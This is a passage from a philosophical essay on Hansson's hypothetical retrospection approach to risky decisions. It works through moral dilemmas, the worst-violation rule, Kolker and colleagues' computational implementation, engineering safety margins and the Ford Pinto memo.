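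This also helps with the slave-owner. The people he enslaved could have told him what was wrong with slavery, so he did not need to know the values of a later century. Part of his failure was ignoring objections available in 1780, much as the factory owner failed to call an electrician. But some slave-owners heard those objections and rejected them, and the method cannot correct a person who listens and still sincerely sees nothing wrong.

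Doubt about present values is also a reason to prefer decisions that people can undo. A regulator who is unsure about a new technology can license it for five years and then review the licence. But other considerations can favour an irrevocable decision. The Russian wants his gift to be irrevocable because he expects his values to get worse, and the peasants can't safely build on land that he might take back.

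## When no option is defensible in every branch

Under hypothetical retrospection, a decision-maker should choose an option that she could defend in every branch. But Hansson thinks there may be no such option when the stakes are high and people's interests conflict. The precautions that would satisfy people after an unlikely disaster may cost so much that she could not defend them in the much likelier branches where no disaster happens.

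Suppose a hurricane has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a nursing home with 100 frail residents. If the managers move everyone inland, the journey will probably kill two residents. If everyone stays and the hurricane hits, about 40 will drown. The expected number of deaths is two either way, since 0.05 × 40 = 2. If the residents stay and the hurricane hits, the managers must explain to about 40 families why they didn't evacuate, and if they evacuate and the hurricane turns away, they must explain to two families why their relatives died on a journey that turned out to be unnecessary.

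These conversations would be terrible, but they do not yet show that both options are indefensible. In each branch, the managers can say that the other option was just as dangerous. If that was a good reason before the hurricane, it is still a good reason afterwards, because the hurricane does not change what they knew when they chose.

Both options fail only if the managers wrong somebody whichever they choose and whatever the weather does. Suppose also that 40 residents refuse to leave. The other 60 have dementia, and the managers have promised their families to get them out of the way of any hurricane. There are too few staff to split the group. Moving everyone means forcing 40 people onto a journey that could kill them, and staying means breaking a promise to protect 60 people who cannot protect themselves.

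### Whether every option can be wrong

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces a moral dilemma when she is required to do each of two things and can do either but not both, so she seems bound to do something wrong whatever she does. Hansson extends the idea to risky choices, calling a choice a dilemma when every option is unacceptable in at least one of its branches.

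*A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) does not count a choice as a dilemma when someone must choose among equally needy people and none of them has a particular claim on her help. A passing bus driver with room for half the residents would have an awful decision to make, but she would not wrong the people she left behind. The managers can't say this about the residents they leave behind, because they have taken on duties to all of them.

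The same paper also gives a reason to doubt that the managers face a dilemma. An action cannot be both wrong and the right thing to do. So if breaking the promise is the right thing in the circumstances, the managers have done nothing wrong, although they may still owe the families an apology.

Hansson's method seems to invite this objection because every judgement in it compares an option with the others. Managers who choose the least bad option can answer any complaint by saying that everything else was worse. Philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas reply that some acts are wrong in themselves, however bad the alternatives. If staff carry a woman onto a bus against her will, she may accept that the managers had no better option and still insist that they had no right to do it to her.

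Hansson assumes "at least for the sake of argument" that in some cases no option passes, without trying to settle whether such cases exist. In a 1999 article, he had argued that people can choose well in a dilemma they cannot solve by taking an option that is not morally inferior to any other. A person who denies that dilemmas exist could follow the same advice, but would call the chosen option right, while Hansson calls it the best available.

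### The worst-violation rule

The 2007 paper turns this advice into a rule for risky choices. As before, f(a, v) is how far option *a* violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint *v*. The decision-maker faces a dilemma if every option *a* has at least one viewpoint *v* from which

f(a, v) > 0

She should then find the largest violation that each option has from any viewpoint that could follow it. She chooses an option *a* whose largest violation is no greater than that of any other option *a′*:

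maxᵥ f(a, v) ≤ maxᵥ f(a′, v) for every *a′*

Hansson admits that this notation is more exact than anyone's moral judgement. But the rule depends only on how the violations rank, so squaring every grade would not change the choice.

It is useful to compare the rule with two others that she might use when nothing passes. She could minimise the chance of ending up in a branch where her choice is indefensible, or she could minimise the average violation, weighting each grade by its probability. The table gives three invented options:

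| Option | Violation | Worst violation | Chance of a violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in every branch | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| B | 9 in a branch with a 1% chance, otherwise none | 9 | 1% | 0.09 |
| C | 1 in a branch with a 2% chance, otherwise none | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |

If only A and B are available, the worst-violation rule selects A, since A's worst violation is 2 and B's is 9. The decision-maker accepts a small but certain wrong to avoid a grave but unlikely one. The other two rules select B.

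Minimising the chance of a violation ignores how serious the violation is. This rule selects B over C because 1 per cent is less than 2 per cent, and it would do so even if the 9 stood for a preventable death and the 1 for a missed appointment. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, cites a related result by Martin Peterson, who showed that minimising the probability of harm leads to problems when some harms are worse than others.

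Minimising the average violation takes account of both severity and probability, but it requires numbers for both. It is expected utility with violations in place of losses, and it allows enough small wrongs to outweigh a grave one. Of the three rules, only the worst-violation rule can be used when nobody can put a probability on the branches.

However, that rule does not distinguish between options with the same maximum violation. Suppose a fourth option, D, involves a violation of degree 9 in every branch. It has the same maximum as B, so the rule permits either, although B is clearly better. In decision theory, a refinement of maximin called *leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst cases. Hansson could adopt a similar tie-breaker, but his principles do not include one.

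Hansson may have changed the rule in his 2013 book. Kolker and colleagues, who worked from the book, write that when no option passes, one should maximise acceptability in the most probable branches. Their program chooses the action with the greatest total probability of acceptable branches. But Betz cites the book for its "degrees of unacceptability", which Hansson wouldn't need if he only counted acceptable branches. So Hansson seems to have kept the grading, even if he changed the rule.

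If the book gives more weight to likely branches, this may be partly because its subject is narrower. Hansson (2013), in *Reflecting on the Future*, sets aside conflicts between people and considers cases like a person who risks only herself, or a group that shares the risks and benefits equally. A climber who accepts a small chance of disaster for a very likely good day doesn't have to justify the risk to anyone else. The 2007 paper also covers people who bear a risk and gain nothing from it. Those people could reasonably object to a rule that neglected the unlikely branch in which they die.

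### Whether this is maximin again

The worst-violation rule looks like maximin, which Hansson had criticised for ignoring probabilities. He argues that his own rule escapes this criticism because it starts from the grade f(a, v) rather than from how bad the outcomes are, as maximin does, and whoever assigns that grade should already have considered what was known about probabilities at the time.

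The factory owner's choice between an alarm and sprinklers shows this difference. Maximin requires the sprinklers however unlikely a fire is, but an owner who spent the savings on machine guards can defend the alarm even after a fire. The alarm's violation in that branch is then 0, and the worst-violation rule never applies.

The reply also changes how one should read option B. The 9 must be a grade that reflects the branch's 1 per cent chance as well as how bad the result is, so multiplying it by 1 per cent would count the improbability twice. If the chance fell to one in a billion, the grade should fall too, perhaps to 0, and then B would pass.

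Imposing a 1 per cent risk can be a grave wrong. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver with 100 chambers, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger for fun. Telling a small lie would be better than doing that. His act is just as wrong if the gun doesn't fire. If f depends only on what he knew and why he acted, he should grade the act the same in every branch, rather than 9 in the branch where the gun fires and 0 in the others.

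One objection is that the verdict on an option should not vary with the viewpoint. If this is right, taking the maximum over viewpoints makes no difference, and Hansson's 2007 rule tells people in a dilemma to choose the least wrong option, which is sensible advice. Minimising the chance of an indefensible result would not help them choose, because every option in a dilemma would be certain to be indefensible. This is a good reason to prefer Hansson's rule.

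The grades can differ between branches if results affect how wrong a choice was, as Thomas Nagel thought. An unlikely bad result can then determine which option the rule selects, and the rule comes close to maximin. The grades can also differ because the decision-maker has judged inconsistently. In that case, taking the maximum means relying on her harshest judgement, which she may well have reached while picturing a disaster.

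### Who decides how bad a violation is

Hansson's reply to the charge that his method amounts to maximin depends entirely on the grades, but he doesn't say how to assign them. There seems to be little published criticism of the method. The closest comes from Kolker and colleagues, who tried to use it. They note that Hansson gives no steps for comparing the branches of different options, so they had to devise their own.

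Betz suggests that a person can arrive at degrees of unacceptability by working through the arguments about the options and taking a coherent position on them. In a debate about geoengineering, for example, it may be impossible to accept a precautionary principle, sustainability goals and a general ban on risky technologies all at once, in which case anyone who takes part has to find a balance between them. Working through the arguments should help a person find out what she thinks, but two people can hold different coherent positions.

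Hansson's defence is that he is offering a framework for argument, which does not have to include the criteria. He compares it with Rawls's theory of justice, which contains both a way of reasoning, in which people imagine not knowing their own place in society, and the principles Rawls thinks it leads to. Rawls said a reader could accept either part without the other. Hypothetical retrospection corresponds to the way of reasoning, though Hansson wants people to apply it directly to the decision they face instead of using it to derive general rules.

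This defence is little help to the managers, who have to decide before the roads flood. Hansson's criterion requires a social system of risk-taking to work to each person's advantage. Under it, someone who never drives may have to accept the danger from other people's cars in exchange for using a wood stove that pollutes more than theirs. But people can disagree about whether that exchange is fair, and the criterion does not settle what the managers should do about residents who refuse to be rescued.

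Suppose one manager thinks forcing people onto the buses is a violation of degree 6 and breaking the promise is one of degree 4. Another grades them the other way round. Both follow the rule correctly but reach opposite conclusions.

Hansson hopes that the method will sometimes reduce such disagreement. In his experience of risk management, people who argue after an accident mostly agree on what should have been done and disagree about who should have done it. He leaves open whether imagining accidents has the same effect, but if it does, people might agree in time to prevent real ones. The method seems least likely to help in a dilemma. After a real accident, only one branch has happened, so it's easy to agree on the precaution that would have prevented it. The managers have to imagine both the people who drown in the home and those who die on the bus, and the two groups would have needed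 opposite precautions.

A person may also be unable to rank two violations. One manager might think that forcing people and abandoning them are different kinds of wrong, neither worse than the other but not exactly equal. The formula then fails, because it works only if she can compare every pair of grades. Hansson's 1999 advice still works, since it only requires an option that is not inferior to any other. Both moving and staying would meet that condition. If nurses were available, moving everyone without one on the buses would fail it, because that is clearly worse than moving them with one.

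Rival theories also need outside judgements, such as how many deaths a freedom is worth or how small a risk must be before a right against it lapses. *Risk Ethics* adds that it would be implausible to set such a limit without considering the risk's benefits.

Hansson's method, like expected utility, depends on values that its user supplies. But expected utility gives a definite answer once she has supplied them, and anyone who dislikes the answer can see which number to dispute. A user of hypothetical retrospection can grade the violations to suit the option she already prefers, and nothing in the method will expose this unless she has to give her reasons to somebody else. The managers could guard against this by grading each violation separately, in writing, before they discuss which option to choose.

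### When uncertainty leaves several options open

A critic might also complain that several options often pass and the method does not choose between them. Hansson sees this as an advantage. It fits his idea of uncertainty transduction, in which uncertainty about the facts becomes freedom in what one may do.

His simplest example is a man buying his wife a theatre ticket for her birthday. If the man knows which of two plays she would prefer, he will probably feel obliged to choose that one. If he has only a vague idea, he may feel free to choose the one he would rather see himself. Suppose he chooses the play he wants to see and she is bored. If he knew she would prefer the other play, he has no good defence, but if he had only a vague idea, he can say that he had no firm reason to expect it.

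By the same reasoning, the doctor with two drugs had more freedom when the committee's estimates were uncertain. Hansson adds that this holds even if the true figures are as likely to be higher as lower. He also discusses clinical trials, in which doctors assign patients at random, typically to either a new treatment or a familiar one. Letting chance decide a patient's treatment would normally be wrong, but on an influential view, a trial is permissible because nobody yet knows which treatment is better.

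The managers' forecast of 5 per cent is uncertain in this way. If the true chance of the hurricane could be anything from 2 to 10 per cent, staying could mean 0.8 to 4 expected deaths, compared with two from moving. Neither option is clearly safer, so it is hard to argue from expected deaths that the managers must choose one of them. The dilemma remains, however, because the complaints about force and the broken promise do not depend on the forecast.

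But uncertainty can also take away freedom. A company that releases a chemical into a river without knowing whether it is poisonous can hardly argue that its ignorance gave it more freedom. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, which argues that the principle can be a coherent decision rule, quotes the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

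Hansson acknowledges that the moral effects of uncertainty can go in different directions, and claims only a general tendency. The tendency is plausible when the uncertainty affects all the options about equally, as it does with the plays, the drugs and the treatments in a trial. It is much less plausible when one option might be disastrous and another is known to be fairly safe. If people downstream fell ill, the company would have to explain why it had not kept the chemical out of the river until it knew more.

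### What the managers still owe

Suppose the managers decide that forcing people to leave is the lesser violation, and they move everyone. The hurricane turns away, and a woman who had refused to leave dies on the journey. Even if the managers chose as well as they could, forcing her to leave was still a violation, because the worst-violation rule only compares violations with each other.

The managers therefore owe her family an apology, whatever compensation is possible, and an honest account of what happened, including that she said no. They also owe an apology to the residents who refused to go and came home safely, because forcing them onto the bus wronged them however the journey ended.

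Someone who agrees with *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* can accept nearly all of this, since on that view a person may owe an apology for doing the right thing. The remaining disagreement is whether the managers should feel guilty or only sorry. Either way, they have more to answer for than Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child accidentally and through no fault of his own, because they knowingly overrode the woman's refusal.

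The managers should also ask how they came to have only bad options. They made the families a promise they could keep only by forcing other residents to leave, and they employed too few staff to split the group. A year earlier, they could have hired more people or told the families that an evacuation might not be possible. They may find those earlier decisions harder to defend than the one they made as the hurricane approached.

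## Carrying out the procedure by computer

Hansson's instructions for hypothetical retrospection leave some things to the user's judgement, but a programmer has to spell everything out. Kolker and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Manchester, did this in 2023 for machines whose decisions affect people. They turned each comparison between branches into a short dispute.

### Arguments and attacks

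The program starts with a list of options, the branches that could follow each one, and their probabilities. Users can enter a probability as a number or as a word such as "probable", which stands for 75 per cent, give or take 12, on a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports.

For every branch, the program generates an argument that the option leading to it was acceptable, given the situation at the start. An argument for a different option *attacks* this one if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

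1. Did this branch violate a moral principle that the other branch did not?
2. Did this option make violating that principle more probable than the other option did?

The second question enforces the information constraint. The program has no hindsight bias, because it uses the same probabilities in every branch.

An option's *acceptability* is the total probability of its branches whose arguments are unattacked. It is 1 if the arguments in every branch are unattacked. The program picks the option with the highest acceptability.

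Hansson's choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday has three branches: the apple, the holiday and nothing. To judge them by their consequences, the program checks whether one branch had lower utility than another, and whether the option that led to it had lower expected utility. Kolker and colleagues doubt that any number of apples is as valuable as a holiday, so they put the two in separate *utility classes*. A difference in the higher class outweighs any difference in the lower one.

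The holiday branch attacks the apple branch, because the apple is worth less and taking it gave up a 50 per cent chance of the holiday. The apple branch cannot attack the branch where the toss is lost. Losing leaves the person with nothing, which is worse than having an apple, but the toss offered better prospects, so the answer to the second question is no. The toss therefore has an acceptability of 1 and the apple has 0.

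The classes work badly at long odds. The program would still choose the toss if the chance of a holiday were one in a million and the alternative were an apple every day for life. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that the case for gambling is then much weaker.

### The library

The main example is a university's automated library. A student logs on the night before a test, and the system detects that all the other students, who began revising a month ago, have borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book or ignore this pattern. A recommendation would help her, but it would use the other students' data without their consent, and they might think the recommendation unfair.

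If the system recommends the book, she has a 0.6 chance of using it. Her chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so a recommendation raises her chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The other students also have a 0.05 chance of finding out. Recommending therefore has eight branches. The most likely is that she uses the book, passes and nobody finds out, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.399. Ignoring has two branches, in which she passes (0.3) or fails (0.7).

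Kolker and colleagues ran the program with five sets of values:

| What counts | Expected score if it recommends | Expected score if it ignores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, others finding out −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, others finding out −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Passing +1, others finding out −1 in a higher class | −0.05 in the higher class | 0 in the higher class | Ignore |
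| Passing +1, misusing data forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore |

With the first set, the branches in which she passes after a recommendation attack the one in which she fails without it. Ignoring therefore has an acceptability of 0.3, while recommending has 1. (When Kolker and colleagues discuss this case, they give the failing branch a probability of 0.3, but in the last case they give it 0.7, which is what their set-up implies. The verdict is the same either way.)

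In the last case, no option passes. Every branch that follows a recommendation breaks the rule about data, and the branch in which the student fails without help can still be attacked. Recommending the book has an acceptability of 0 and ignoring it has 0.3, so the program ignores it.

The first three verdicts match those of expected utility because, when the program scores everything on a single scale, an attack succeeds only if the attacking option has the higher expected utility. The option with the highest expected utility therefore cannot be attacked, and it can attack at least one branch of every other option. So, apart from ties, the program chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the rule Hansson wanted to improve on. It can depart from that rule only if its users add utility classes, prohibitions or a second moral theory.

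The first question also makes the verdict depend on luck. Ignoring the book is acceptable if the student passes and unacceptable if she fails, although the library had the same information in both branches. Someone who objects to this could drop the question, but each option would then be open to attack in all of its branches or in none. Whenever no option passed, every option would have an acceptability of 0, and the program would have no basis for choosing.

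Kolker and colleagues ask how their procedure differs from examining the consequences directly. They answer that it gives a machine a way to choose and to explain its choice, and that it helps people judge more clearly. Hansson's answer, that imagined hindsight adds seriousness, cannot apply to a program, so the benefit for machines is mainly the explanation. A user who objects to a decision can see which branch counted against it and which probabilities were used to defend it.

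### The stolen insulin

In their 2025 extension, Kolker and colleagues judge whole *policies*, which specify what to do in each situation at each time. A branch is then a complete sequence of actions and events. Users can also rank moral theories, or leave them tied if unsure. A lower-ranked theory cannot support an attack on a policy that a higher-ranked theory prefers.

The program now calculates each policy's *non-acceptability*, roughly the probability of ending in a branch open to attack, summed over the theories. It picks the policy with the lowest total.

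The test case comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and may die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to enter her house and take it.

In the simple version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both live, a 0.15 chance that only Hal dies, a 0.15 chance that only Carla dies and a 0.1 chance that both die. The expected number of deaths is 0.84 if he waits and 0.5 if he steals. A utilitarian would therefore tell him to steal, while an absolute rule against stealing requires him to wait.

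If the two theories are tied, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, because there is a utilitarian objection to it in every branch in which Hal dies. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 1.0, because it breaks the rule in every branch. The program therefore selects waiting, which will probably result in Hal's death.

This happens because the program takes account of how probable a violation is but not how serious it is, so a certain theft counts for more than an 84 per cent chance of a death. Hansson's 2007 rule instead compares how serious the worst violations are. Users who think theft is the lesser wrong can rank utilitarianism above the rule against theft, but then that rule has no effect whenever the two conflict.

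### A longer wait

The larger version divides 200 minutes into steps of ten. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each step without insulin, and a 0.2 chance of being caught if he goes to Carla's house. Once inside, he can leave money, search for the insulin and decide whether to take it. Without it, Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in each step. The program treated Hal's interests and Carla's as separate theories:

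| Theories and their ranking | Policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's interests tied | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's interests first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's interests first | Steal | 0 |
| Both tied with an absolute rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's interests tied with a rule allowing theft with compensation, Carla's interests below | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

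The 0.109 in the first row seems to be the probability that the theft kills Carla. In Kolker and colleagues' set-up, Hal gets the insulin only if nobody catches him and he survives two steps, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. Carla must then survive the remaining 18 steps without it, and her chance of dying is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.85. Multiplying the two gives 0.109. Kolker and colleagues instead suggest that the figure arises because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway.

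The absolute rule adds 0.128, the probability that a theft takes place. This probability is low because Hal will usually die or be arrested before he can steal anything. That is why stealing wins here even with the rule, although it lost in the simple version.

The plan to steal saves Hal with a probability of about 13 per cent and kills Carla with a probability of about 11 per cent. The net gain is very small, but the program ranks stealing far above waiting, because waiting has a non-acceptability of almost 1. The program counts against waiting every branch in which Hal waits and dies, although in most cases he would have died even if he had gone to Carla's house. If Carla were certain to die after a theft, stealing would have a non-acceptability of only 0.128 and would still rank above waiting, though it would save no lives on average.

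In Hansson's version, Hal could defend waiting by saying that going would have helped him very little and put Carla in danger. The program cannot weigh this defence properly, because each attack either succeeds completely or fails.

The last row is also hard to interpret. Kolker and colleagues say that non-acceptability partly recovers when Hal may pay for what he takes. But compensation may not explain the whole drop from 0.237 to 0.147, because according to their labels, Carla's interests also rank lower in this run than in the run with the absolute rule.

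### What people still have to supply

The 2023 program has to be given its branches, while the 2025 version works them out from a model of the situation, though somebody still has to build the model and estimate its probabilities. Neither version looks for new options, such as Hal telephoning Carla or calling an ambulance, or the library asking the other students for permission to use their data.

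Both versions look back only from the ends of branches, but they can take account of a rule broken along the way because the branch records it. Kolker and colleagues leave open what to do when an action makes somebody unhappy and the machine compensates her before the end. If only her final state counts, the program will miss a complaint she could have made earlier.

The people who must approve a system, such as its owners, regulators and those it affects, choose and rank the moral theories it uses. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing a procedure for combining moral views is itself a moral decision. Their example is a program that decides whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. If its designers put preserving history first, the program must leave the photograph up. If they instead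 give removal 3 points and leaving it up 4, and permit any action that scores above zero, the program may do either.

The 2023 program contains a choice of this kind, which a programmer could make in a line of code without noticing that it was a moral one. Two branches can attack each other, each on the basis of a different theory. The printed algorithm cancels such attacks, while the library example counts both. The verdict in the library example is the same either way, but the difference matters if we add a rule against gambling to the choice between the apple and the coin. If opposed attacks cancel, the apple has an acceptability of 1 and the toss 0.5, so the program selects the apple. If both attacks count, each option has an acceptability of 0 and the program ranks them equally.

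Baum and Slavkovik also consider what a machine should do when no option is permissible. It could choose the least objectionable one, ask for outside help or delay acting. Kolker and colleagues' program always chooses. They present this as an advantage over an earlier system that might find no moral solution. Choosing is sensible when Hal has minutes to live. With more time, a machine could report that every option had failed and let a person decide, especially since its ranking ignores how serious the failures are.

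The 2025 paper appears to be the group's latest work on the method. Its program solved the larger insulin problem in about 45 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop, but that problem has only 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of branches can grow exponentially as a problem gets longer, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the program only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

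## Using the method in engineering and technology assessment

Hansson's short rule for risk managers is to make a decision they could still defend after an accident. He aims it at the careless acts and omissions behind many serious accidents, and thinks people could avoid such carelessness by imagining the accident first. Official accident investigation boards ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it happening again. They don't ask whether the accident was an acceptable part of an expected utility calculation, so a manager who can show only such a calculation will have trouble answering them.

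### From the first drawing to the last inspection

When an engineer designs a footbridge over a railway next to a football stadium, her client may already have chosen the width. Hansson (2018), in *Risk Analysis under Structural Uncertainty*, points out that safety decisions often begin before anyone has settled which issues to decide, when to decide them or what the options are. If people later die in a crush on a narrow bridge, the engineer can't defend herself by saying she chose the strongest narrow design, because she could have asked for a wider one.

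She also has to choose a safety margin. Engineers express this as a *safety factor*, the load that would break a structure divided by the greatest load they expect it to carry. She may calculate that a factor of 1.3 is enough. But the steel may be weaker than the supplier promised, a builder may leave out a bolt, or the bridge may fail in a way no engineer has seen before. She can't put reliable probabilities on these things, so risk calculations tend to leave them out. After a collapse, "my calculations ruled this out" would be a poor defence, because she knew when she chose the margin that such calculations are sometimes wrong.

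Backup systems can give false comfort for a similar reason. Suppose a chemical plant has two safety valves, each with a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year, and a disaster happens only if both fail. If the valves fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 250,000. But one fire could disable both valves, or a technician could make the same mistake on both. If one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000, 25 times as high.

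A larger safety margin isn't always easier to defend. If the engineer insists on a safety factor of 10 and the city can't afford the bridge, football supporters will keep walking across the tracks. An engineer who follows only the short rule, and so considers only a collapse, will overlook the people who die on the tracks.

An engineer designing a bridge should write down the loads she assumed, the options she rejected and her reasons, so that she can later check her memory against a record made before hindsight distorted it. But the record may come to be judged by whether it would satisfy the company's lawyers, and a manager can collect a great deal of paperwork without making anything safer. Hansson means a moral defence, so the engineer should ask whether she could give her reasons to an injured person as well as to a court.

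An engineer can defend a bridge's original design by what she knew at the time, but keeping the bridge open is a new decision each year. If inspectors find cracks in a similar bridge elsewhere, she has to reassess hers. It would help to agree on what evidence would make her close it, before closure becomes expensive and embarrassing.

### The right not to be exposed to risk

Whether a defence is good depends on moral views, and Hansson brings some of his own. One is that each person has a right not to have others expose her to danger. This extends the familiar rule that I may not damage your property, even slightly, to bring a larger gain to myself or somebody else.

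Hansson accepts that people's right not to be exposed to risk must be overridden much more often than their right not to be harmed, or social life would be impossible. Risk analysts usually justify everyday dangers, such as smoke from a neighbour's chimney, by saying that the risk is tiny or that society gains more than it loses. Hansson objects that both justifications treat the risk as if it were separate from the people who bear it. He therefore requires that the exposure be part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person.

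He thinks this condition follows naturally from hypothetical retrospection, because someone using the method compares whole courses of action. A pedestrian who objects to other people's cars can't realistically ask for a town where only she may drive, so she has to compare a town where everyone may drive with one where nobody may.

An invented example shows how this differs from adding up all the risks and benefits. An incinerator saves 100,000 households €100 a year each, or €10 million. The 50 households next to it bear health risks that they value at €50,000 a year each, or €2.5 million. A risk-benefit analyst would approve the incinerator because the benefits exceed the risks by €7.5 million. It fails Hansson's condition because each neighbour bears a risk valued at €50,000 for a gain of at most €100. But if the 100,000 households paid €30 each, every neighbour could receive €60,000 and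 everyone would be better off. Cost-benefit analysts typically ask only whether the winners *could* compensate the losers. Hansson's condition would require some such compensation to actually take place, and even then a neighbour might object that she never agreed to accept the risk for money.

The condition is vague about what counts as a "system". Ross and Athanassoulis, in *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking*, also justify driving by its shared risks and benefits, but they make an exception for someone who walks everywhere all her life. Hansson could reply that she benefits from ambulances and delivery vans. But then the incinerator's owner could say that his neighbours benefit from living in an industrial society, and almost nothing would fail the test. It seems better to compare realistic alternatives, as Hansson does with cars. If the owner fitted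 better filters, the neighbours would be better off and would still have the benefits of industrial society.

### Ethical risk analysis

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, offers a more organised way to ask who bears a risk and who gains from it. It has three steps:

1. Identify the people concerned and classify them as risk-exposed, beneficiaries or decision-makers. One person can have several of these roles.
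2. Classify the roles in more detail and look for ethically problematic combinations. A manager who profits from a danger that only other people bear is an obvious example.
3. Deliberate further about each individual's balance of risks and benefits, the distribution of both, people's rights, and who has power over whom. This step also covers the duties of people such as experts and journalists.

Hypothetical retrospection complements ethical risk analysis, though it is not one of its steps. Ethical risk analysis helps a decision-maker identify the people she may have to answer to, and in hypothetical retrospection she imagines answering them. She still needs an ordinary risk analysis to estimate how likely and how severe the harms are.

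### The Ford Pinto

Justice Tamura's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor*, the most famous lawsuit about the Pinto, describes the accident that led to the case. In 1972, the car stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns to his face and entire body.

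Ford had crash-tested the car before production. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, a crash into a fixed barrier at 21 miles per hour tore the fuel neck from the tank, and a bolt head punctured the tank. In at least one test, fuel entered the driver's compartment. Quimbee's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* says that Ford could have corrected the weakness with relatively cheap design changes, but that its employees and executives were rushing to bring the car to market.

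In 1978, a jury awarded Mrs Gray's family $559,680. It awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and another $125 million to punish Ford. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. The law firm Horvitz & Levy (2010) points out that the Court of Appeal upheld the lower figure, although a newspaper later reported that the court had ordered Ford to pay the full $125 million.

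The public remembers the case mainly for a memo. In 1973, the Ford analysts E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby estimated the costs and benefits of making vehicles leak less fuel in crashes:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
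| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.50 million |

The benefits came to about $49.5 million, far below the cost. After the magazine *Mother Jones* publicised the memo in 1977, many people concluded that Ford had not changed the Pinto's fuel tank because paying the victims was cheaper.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected this account in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). Ford had sent the memo to the federal safety regulator to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales for the whole American market, not just Pintos. The $200,000 was the regulator's estimate of what a death costs society, not Ford's estimate of what it would pay in court. Schwartz also found far fewer deaths than people had alleged. The trade publication WardsAuto reports that the number was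 not in the thousands, and the regulator had counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires.

The memo therefore can't explain how Ford chose the Pinto's fuel tank, which the company had designed several years earlier. But it is a good example of the kind of calculation Hansson criticises. Its result depends heavily on the price put on a life, since the benefits would have equalled the costs at about $690,000 per death.

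Hypothetical retrospection can also be applied to the tank itself. Ford could have sold the car as it was, strengthened the tank, or told buyers about the crash tests and offered a stronger tank as an extra. If strengthening the tank cost $15 a car, doing so for the 1.5 million cars that Ford recalled in 1978 would have cost $22.5 million, or about $830,000 for each of the 27 deaths, even if it had prevented them all. This calculation leaves out survivors such as Grimshaw and any later deaths. Still, an analyst who valued a life at $200,000 might well have advised Ford not to strengthen the tank. Schwartz's lower death count makes the calculation more favourable to Ford.

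After the fire, a Ford executive would have to defend the tank's design to Grimshaw. He could say that almost all Pintos never catch fire, that no car is perfectly safe, and that no federal standard yet covered fuel leaks in rear-end collisions. These would be strong arguments if Ford had spent the $15 on better brakes that it expected to save more lives. But if Ford rejected the changes to save money and get the car on sale sooner, his defense is much weaker. He also knew about the crash tests, and the people in the car didn't. Some buyers might have preferred to save $15 and accept roughly a 1 in 55,000 chance of a fatal fire, but Ford didn't give them that choice. Offering the stronger tank as an extra would have answered this complaint for buyers, but not for Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger who didn't choose the car.

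If Ford had fitted a stronger tank, an owner who scrapped her Pinto after ten years without a fire could complain that she had spent $15 on protection she never needed, which is hardly a serious complaint. If Ford had left the tank weak, she might be $15 better off, but Ford would still have exposed her to a danger it knew about and didn't mention. Ford's executives also could not expect a future without any fires, because they were designing a car for a very large number of buyers, and other drivers were bound to hit some of those cars from behind.

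One objection is that every car could be safer. A hundred improvements at $15 each would have added $1,500 to a car that sold for about $2,000. Ford could defend leaving some out, as long as it chose among them by how much they protected people. The jurors may also have overestimated how clear the danger had been, since they knew about the fire. But Ford had evidence of the danger from crash tests before it sold any Pintos.

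### When nobody knows the probabilities

New technologies often have no accident record and nothing as informative as a crash test. Hansson's *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004) therefore examines arguments about nanotechnology that appeal to the mere possibility of some good or bad effect. He later developed a five-step procedure for assessing such arguments about any technology:

1. Look for possibilities that point in different directions, not just the alarming ones.
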